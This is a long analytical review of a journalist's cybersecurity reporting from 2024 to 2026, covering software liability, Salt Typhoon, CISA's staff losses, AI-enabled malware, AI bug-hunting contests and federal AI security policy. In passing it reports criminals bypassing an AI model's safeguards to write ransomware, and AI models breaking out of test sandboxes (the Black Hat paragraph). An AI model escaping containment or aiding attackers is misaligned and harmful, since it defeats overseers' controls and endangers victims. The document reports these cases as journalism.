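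Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, said that companies worried about lawsuits would spend less time on more valuable work. The industry also argued that customers could negotiate security terms and switch vendors, and that it was unfair to punish a company for a criminal's deliberate attack. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University replied that regulation had not driven carmakers out of business. Experts told Geller that few customers had the knowledge or bargaining power to demand better terms from a software giant. This answers the market argument well, but the point about deliberate attacks is harder to dismiss. Geller conceded on the podcast that a company facing a foreign government's hackers may do everything possible and still fail.

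In the article, Geller presented his sources' arguments without taking a side. On the podcast, he said that no company would give security the same priority as speed and "shiny features" until customers could sue. So he agreed with the advocates about the cause of the problem, though he did not endorse a particular law.

White House officials were still gathering opinions on liability. They had held a symposium with legal experts, in April 2024 according to Geller but on 27 March according to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024). They expected to finish gathering opinions by the end of March 2025, two months after Biden would leave office. Geller said in December that people did not expect Trump to make liability a priority. Trump's White House has since opposed a related kind of liability. It recommended that states not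 hold AI developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026).

### The cybersecurity forecast and Salt Typhoon

Geller's other WIRED story predicted less regulation, less work on election security and disinformation, and fewer restrictions on military hackers. He noted that the Republican platform promised minimum security standards for critical infrastructure, but his sources did not expect anything as strong as the pipeline rules that followed the Colonial attack. Others made similar predictions. Brookings' *Trump 2.0* (2024), published two days before the podcast, also predicted that Trump would reject new regulation and continue military operations against foreign hackers. An expert interviewed by IT Brew (2024) thought the government would at least partly roll back a rule requiring public companies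 to disclose serious cyberattacks.

The Salt Typhoon campaign had just strengthened the case for regulating telecom companies. A White House official said on 4 December that Chinese hackers had broken into at least eight American carriers and were still in their networks. The hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was wiretapping, and had listened to some calls. Officials said that in two cases they had entered through other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap portal.

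Geller called the intrusions into carriers' networks one of the broadest campaigns the government had ever seen. Carriers had assembled some of their networks through decades of mergers, and he had heard that they might have to take those networks apart and rebuild them to remove the intruders. He did not know how the government could require that.

He also predicted a conflict over encryption, which he had begun covering ten years earlier. CISA was advising Americans to use encrypted apps to protect themselves from Chinese spying, but he expected the new administration to revive the FBI's complaint that police could not read encrypted messages.

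The forecast was right about regulation and elections. Krebs on Security (2025), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported in December that the FCC had moved to roll back stricter security requirements for carriers, which it had based on the 1994 wiretap law. Trump had also dismissed the board investigating Salt Typhoon before it finished its report. The Department of Homeland Security had cut off funding for a center that shared threat information with election officials, and the attorney general had dissolved an FBI task force on foreign influence. Trump had ordered an investigation of Chris Krebs, no relation to the journalist, over his election security work at CISA.

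The prediction about military hacking is harder to check, because most operations are secret. Geller expected Trump to worry less about collateral damage, such as an attack on Russian hackers that disabled a civilian server in Moldova. Cilluffo objected that the military had already been active under both Trump and Biden. Geller agreed that Trump had loosened the rules in his first term and that Biden had left the change in place, which makes the predicted change smaller. *Expect More Covert Action Under Trump* (Uren, 2024) had also predicted bolder operations that November. As Trump took office, Sabin found that his advisers had made vague promises that few people understood. Cyber Command, which carries out such operations, lost its leader in April 2025 and still had no replacement that December.

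Geller wrongly expected voluntary cooperation between the government and companies to "continue to be strong". He reasoned that companies knew they were in trouble and needed help, though he wondered whether the money for CISA's services would last. Companies still needed help, but the government withdrew. It canceled meetings with infrastructure operators, removed the officials they dealt with and ended a program that had let them discuss threats in confidence. Geller documented this withdrawal for Cybersecurity Dive.

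He had seen signs of it before he took that job. On 13 March 2025, in WIRED's *‘People Are Scared’*, he reported that CISA had lost vital support staff, its foreign partnerships were under strain, and new assignments were getting in the way of important work. An employee told him that colleagues were "looking over their shoulder as opposed to looking at the enemy". The story also says that the agency's temporary leader was doing everything she could to appease Trump. That judgment about her motives deserves more caution than the account of conditions inside the agency, which employees could observe directly.

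## Cybersecurity Dive and the growth of AI coverage, 2025–2026

Geller joined Cybersecurity Dive about five weeks after WIRED published his story on conditions inside CISA. He continued to cover the agency's troubles, but AI soon took up a growing share of his reporting.

Informa TechTarget, a business information company, runs Cybersecurity Dive and dozens of similar publications, such as Banking Dive and Utility Dive. It describes their readers as "decision makers", which for Cybersecurity Dive mostly means the executives responsible for a company's security. Like Politico Pro's subscribers, these readers need to know what a new rule would say, but they also need to know which flaws to fix first, what to buy and whom to hire. In *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (October 2026), for example, Geller reported that businesses were looking for hundreds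 of AI security specialists, and pointed to ways into those jobs from older cybersecurity careers.

Geller's author page listed 83 articles on 15 August 2025 and 396 on 30 October 2026, an increase of about five a week. Many are "Dive Briefs", which summarize a piece of news in a few bullet points and then add context. The news is often a report from a company that sells security products or advice. *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators* (2026) is based on work by TrendAI, a security vendor, and *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools* (2026) is based on a survey by EY, a consulting firm. The hiring data came from the SANS Institute, which sells security training.

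All three organizations benefit if readers think they have a gap to fill. The subheadings name TrendAI and EY as the sources, but the headlines state their conclusions as fact. Security companies see intrusions that their customers never make public, so a reporter who ignored these companies would miss a lot. But readers can't easily check the figures, and these briefs are weaker evidence than the stories Geller built from interviews.

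### The headline count

On 15 August 2025, five of the 25 latest headlines on Geller's Cybersecurity Dive author page named AI, and his biography there did not yet mention it. The count rose to ten on 1 April 2026 and eleven by 30 October 2026, when the list covered only that month.

The samples are small, so chance could explain part of the rise. Coverage also grew because AI companies released models that could hack, and everyone who covered security had to write about them. In March 2026 Geller attended the RSAC conference in San Francisco, where AI was a main subject. This probably raised the April figure, though it can't explain October's. Headlines are also a rough measure. The count misses Geller's *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (2026) because the headline doesn't mention AI, though the article draws on a report from IBM, whose clearinghouse uses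 AI to find flaws in open-source software.

The count also does not show that Geller is the site's AI specialist. His colleague David Jones also covers AI, often using research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*, reported the company's warning that attackers were already using AI to move faster than modern defenses could handle.

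### How attackers use AI

In November 2025, Geller's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* reported that Google had found at least five families of malicious software that used AI to change themselves and hide from defenders. Four months later, he wrote about criminals using AI in a simpler way, to write the software for them. IBM had found a program it named Slopoly in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Slopoly had let a gang keep access to a hacked server for more than a week. The sister site CIO Dive also ran the story.

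IBM called the code "relatively unspectacular". Its researchers were more worried about speed and the possibility that gangs would generate new software for every attack. Investigators often link attacks to one group because it reuses its own carefully written code. They would lose that clue if each attack used new code that took little effort to make.

In Geller's own judgment, such reports illustrate the "continuing failure" of AI companies to stop criminals from misusing their models. IBM found that the gang had bypassed whatever restrictions the model had, but it could not identify the model and thought the poor quality of the code suggested a less advanced one. The case is therefore evidence that some safeguards fail, but it provides little evidence about those of the leading companies.

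At RSAC on 23 March, Geller heard a more specific forecast from Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon. He reported in Cybersecurity Dive that she predicted AI would soon help amateurs much more than skilled hackers. Each amateur attack might be easy to block, but so many would exhaust the people who have to examine every alert. She described one gang that had used AI to assemble a ransomware attack but forgotten to include a way to unlock the victim's files. Without one, the victim has no reason to pay, but the damage is permanent.

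Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a similar case that July. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps with little human direction, had rewritten its attack code in 31 seconds. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that discovered the attack, thought someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. An analyst at another company noticed that this attacker, too, had locked the data in a way that made it unrecoverable. The two cases support Kaiser's description of attackers as fast and careless.

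Her ranking of amateurs over experts has held up less well. In June, Google policy director Kate Charlet said at a panel that the company had just reported the first case of an attacker using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that is unknown to the software's maker and has usually taken skill or money to find.

In later stories, Geller returned to the question of how much of this was new. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (2026), from September, reported the view that simple attacks still did far more harm than AI. That is hard to reconcile with what Palo Alto Networks had told Jones eleven days earlier. Part of the difference may be commercial, since a company that sells new defenses has a reason to call the old ones inadequate. The officials were also comparing the damage so far, while Palo Alto Networks was describing how quickly attackers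 were improving.

By December CISA was publishing advice on attacks by AI agents. Geller emphasized that many of the agency's longstanding recommendations still applied. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, covered the same guidance for Help Net Security and pointed out that attackers who use these agents give up stealth for speed. This helps explain why old advice can still work, because a noisy intruder is easier to detect, but the speed is still a problem for an organization that takes days to respond. A day later, Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reported a warning from Palo Alto Networks that security teams would have to restructure to cope with the workload.

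Geller rarely describes the industry's mood in his own voice, but he did after the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. In *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* (2026), he wrote that it was hard to overhear a conversation about anything other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them. Everyone wanted to know how AI would affect their business, he wrote, but "few people had clear answers".

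### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same abilities help defenders. Geller's longest article on this is *How a government contest launched a revolution in AI-based bug hunting*, a feature Cybersecurity Dive published on 18 May 2026. The contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Teams built AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities and write patches to repair them. DARPA awarded the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in August 2025.

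DARPA had planted most of the flaws in the contest, but the systems also found 18 real ones and patched 11, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Geller's feature reports that DARPA then offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000.

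That comes to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. Geller gives $10,000 as the maximum per project, but thirty-odd projects could have earned $830,000 under that cap only if DARPA applied it to each team separately.

The most useful part of the feature explains why the tools have spread slowly among operators of critical infrastructure. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the third-place team, said his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Owners of old industrial equipment often run customized software and cannot easily test whether a patch will break something, so Geller suggests that the tools' ability to check their own fixes may matter more than their ability to find flaws. The main success was a medical device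 project by Trail of Bits, the runner-up, with the Department of Health and Human Services.

Geller is less careful when he compares these tools with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had said was too dangerous to release publicly. He calls the finalists' services much cheaper but "similarly effective". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 using Claude to search its code and find little of value, while the contest's organizers put the average cost of finding and patching a flaw at $152. These figures aren't comparable, because the first covers a whole search and the second covers a single flaw in a contest. Geller also cites no test of the systems against Mythos, and he relies mainly on the finalists, including Theori, which sells its system.

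People who had used Mythos described a much bigger change. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable gave one company's figures at the June panel where Charlet spoke (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). Two years earlier, the company had about 50 urgent flaws to patch, and with Mythos it was finding 40 a day. The model also supplied working attack code for each flaw, so the company could not dismiss them as theoretical. The account is secondhand and the company is unnamed, but it makes Nighswander's remark that "this is the world that we’ve been living in" seem too relaxed.

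The panel supported the part of Geller's feature about fixes. Liz Chernow of Comcast said her company has to check that each patch works and does not take down something else. Schwartz had heard that writing repairs with AI cost more and took more human effort than finding flaws with it. If so, repair becomes the bottleneck when flaws can be found cheaply, and two of Geller's autumn stories cover ways of coping with that bottleneck.

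In September, Geller's *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (2026) reported the end of a bulletin that the government had published since early 2004. The bulletin listed newly disclosed flaws with a severity score for each. Severity alone is a poor guide when there are too many flaws to fix, because a serious flaw on an isolated machine may be less urgent than a moderate one on a machine reachable from the internet. CISA now wants organizations to rank flaws by risk. Its July guidelines, which bind only federal agencies, set deadlines that depend on factors such as whether the affected system is accessible from the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. In the statement Geller quotes, CISA calls the change a modernization and does not mention AI. Geller himself connects it to a flood of AI-discovered flaws, which fits what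 companies were reporting.

The other story concerns the days between learning of a flaw and installing the patch. *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation* (2026) describes Shirudo, free software for Linux that the two companies released on 23 November. An attack and a legitimate request may use the same operating system function, so switching that function off may shut down the whole service. Shirudo lets AI software block suspicious requests and allow the rest while the administrator tests the patch. Geller's explanation relies on the companies' announcements, and the word "safely" in the headline repeats their claim. Such a tool can fail by blocking real customers or by admitting an attacker, and only use outside the two companies will show how often it does.

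### Rules for agents and the June 2026 order

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in early 2026 how to secure AI agents. Geller summarized the responses on 11 March in the Cybersecurity Dive story *Industry to NIST: Keep agentic AI standards flexible and voluntary*. TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements". Two banking associations wanted voluntary guidance with practical examples that each company could adapt to its own risks.

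The headline fairly summarizes the industry's position. In its letter, TechNet (2026) noted that its members were already building and deploying agents, including in critical infrastructure, and so would be subject to any rules. CCIA (2026), another technology association, also asked for "flexible frameworks" and warned that blanket regulation could hold back useful products. Other groups stressed urgency more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* pointed out that testers often find critical flaws in companies' AI systems within minutes, and called for early guidance and frequent revision.

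These positions are compatible as long as the guidance stays voluntary. NIST mostly writes voluntary guidance, so the industry was largely asking it to keep doing so. But voluntary guidance can still have practical effects. The banking groups said guidance would help their members comply with existing regulations, which suggests they expected regulators to take it into account.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that after Mythos appeared, the office of Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, led early calls with technology and security companies about what such models could do. Trump issued his executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Axios described a late draft of the order that would have had the Treasury Department set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and their fixes, with help from CISA, the NSA and the White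 House. Until then, CISA had been the main agency for identifying dangerous flaws and warning people about them.

Ten days after the order, Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told the June panel that he most feared coordination problems that had troubled institutions for decades. A clearinghouse could help with those by giving companies one place to send and receive information, but it would not provide the staff to install the patches. By October, Geller was reporting that the president's AI task force was having trouble with expertise and partnerships.

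### CISA's losses and the vacant posts

CISA, the agency that once would have led this work, had shrunk. On 4 June 2025 Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that about 1,000 people had left the agency through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, leaving around 2,200. The number of staff who advise companies around the country had fallen from about 164 to 97. Those losses directly affect the farms, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford their own experts.

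His figures came from CISA employees who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One said the Cybersecurity Division had lost close to 200 people, while others gave numbers that imply a loss of 250 or 300. Geller printed the different estimates and credited Axios with publishing some of the departure figures first. He also included a statement from CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, that the agency had "the right team in place". Axios later estimated that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce, which matches his total.

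Axios also reported that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not get access to Mythos when other agencies first did. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". However, the acting director planned to hire more than 300 people, and some experts doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure well even before the cuts. Companies have started to organize without it. Cybersecurity Dive's *Deep Dive* page lists a May 2026 feature by Geller on a new industry alliance that wants to lead the protection of critical infrastructure and change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

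Trump's first nominee to run CISA, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. In November Trump chose Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analytics company. Geller wrote that LoSapio lacked a significant management background and appeared never to have worked in government. He drew on LoSapio's LinkedIn profile, which also lists seven years as head of Palantir's network security team and two in his current post. The criticism of his management background is therefore debatable, although neither job is close in scale to running an agency of more than 2,000 people. Geller also described CISA as having spent two years in a "deteriorating limbo", a harsh phrase that his reporting on the departures supports.

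Cairncross's post also became vacant that month. Trump first gave it temporarily to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. An unnamed White House official told Geller that the support she had received changed the president's mind. Because a nominee generally cannot fill the same job on an acting basis, Trump gave the temporary role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was already leading the AI task force. Clayton therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, which sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them, and also coordinates the government's efforts to get such flaws fixed.
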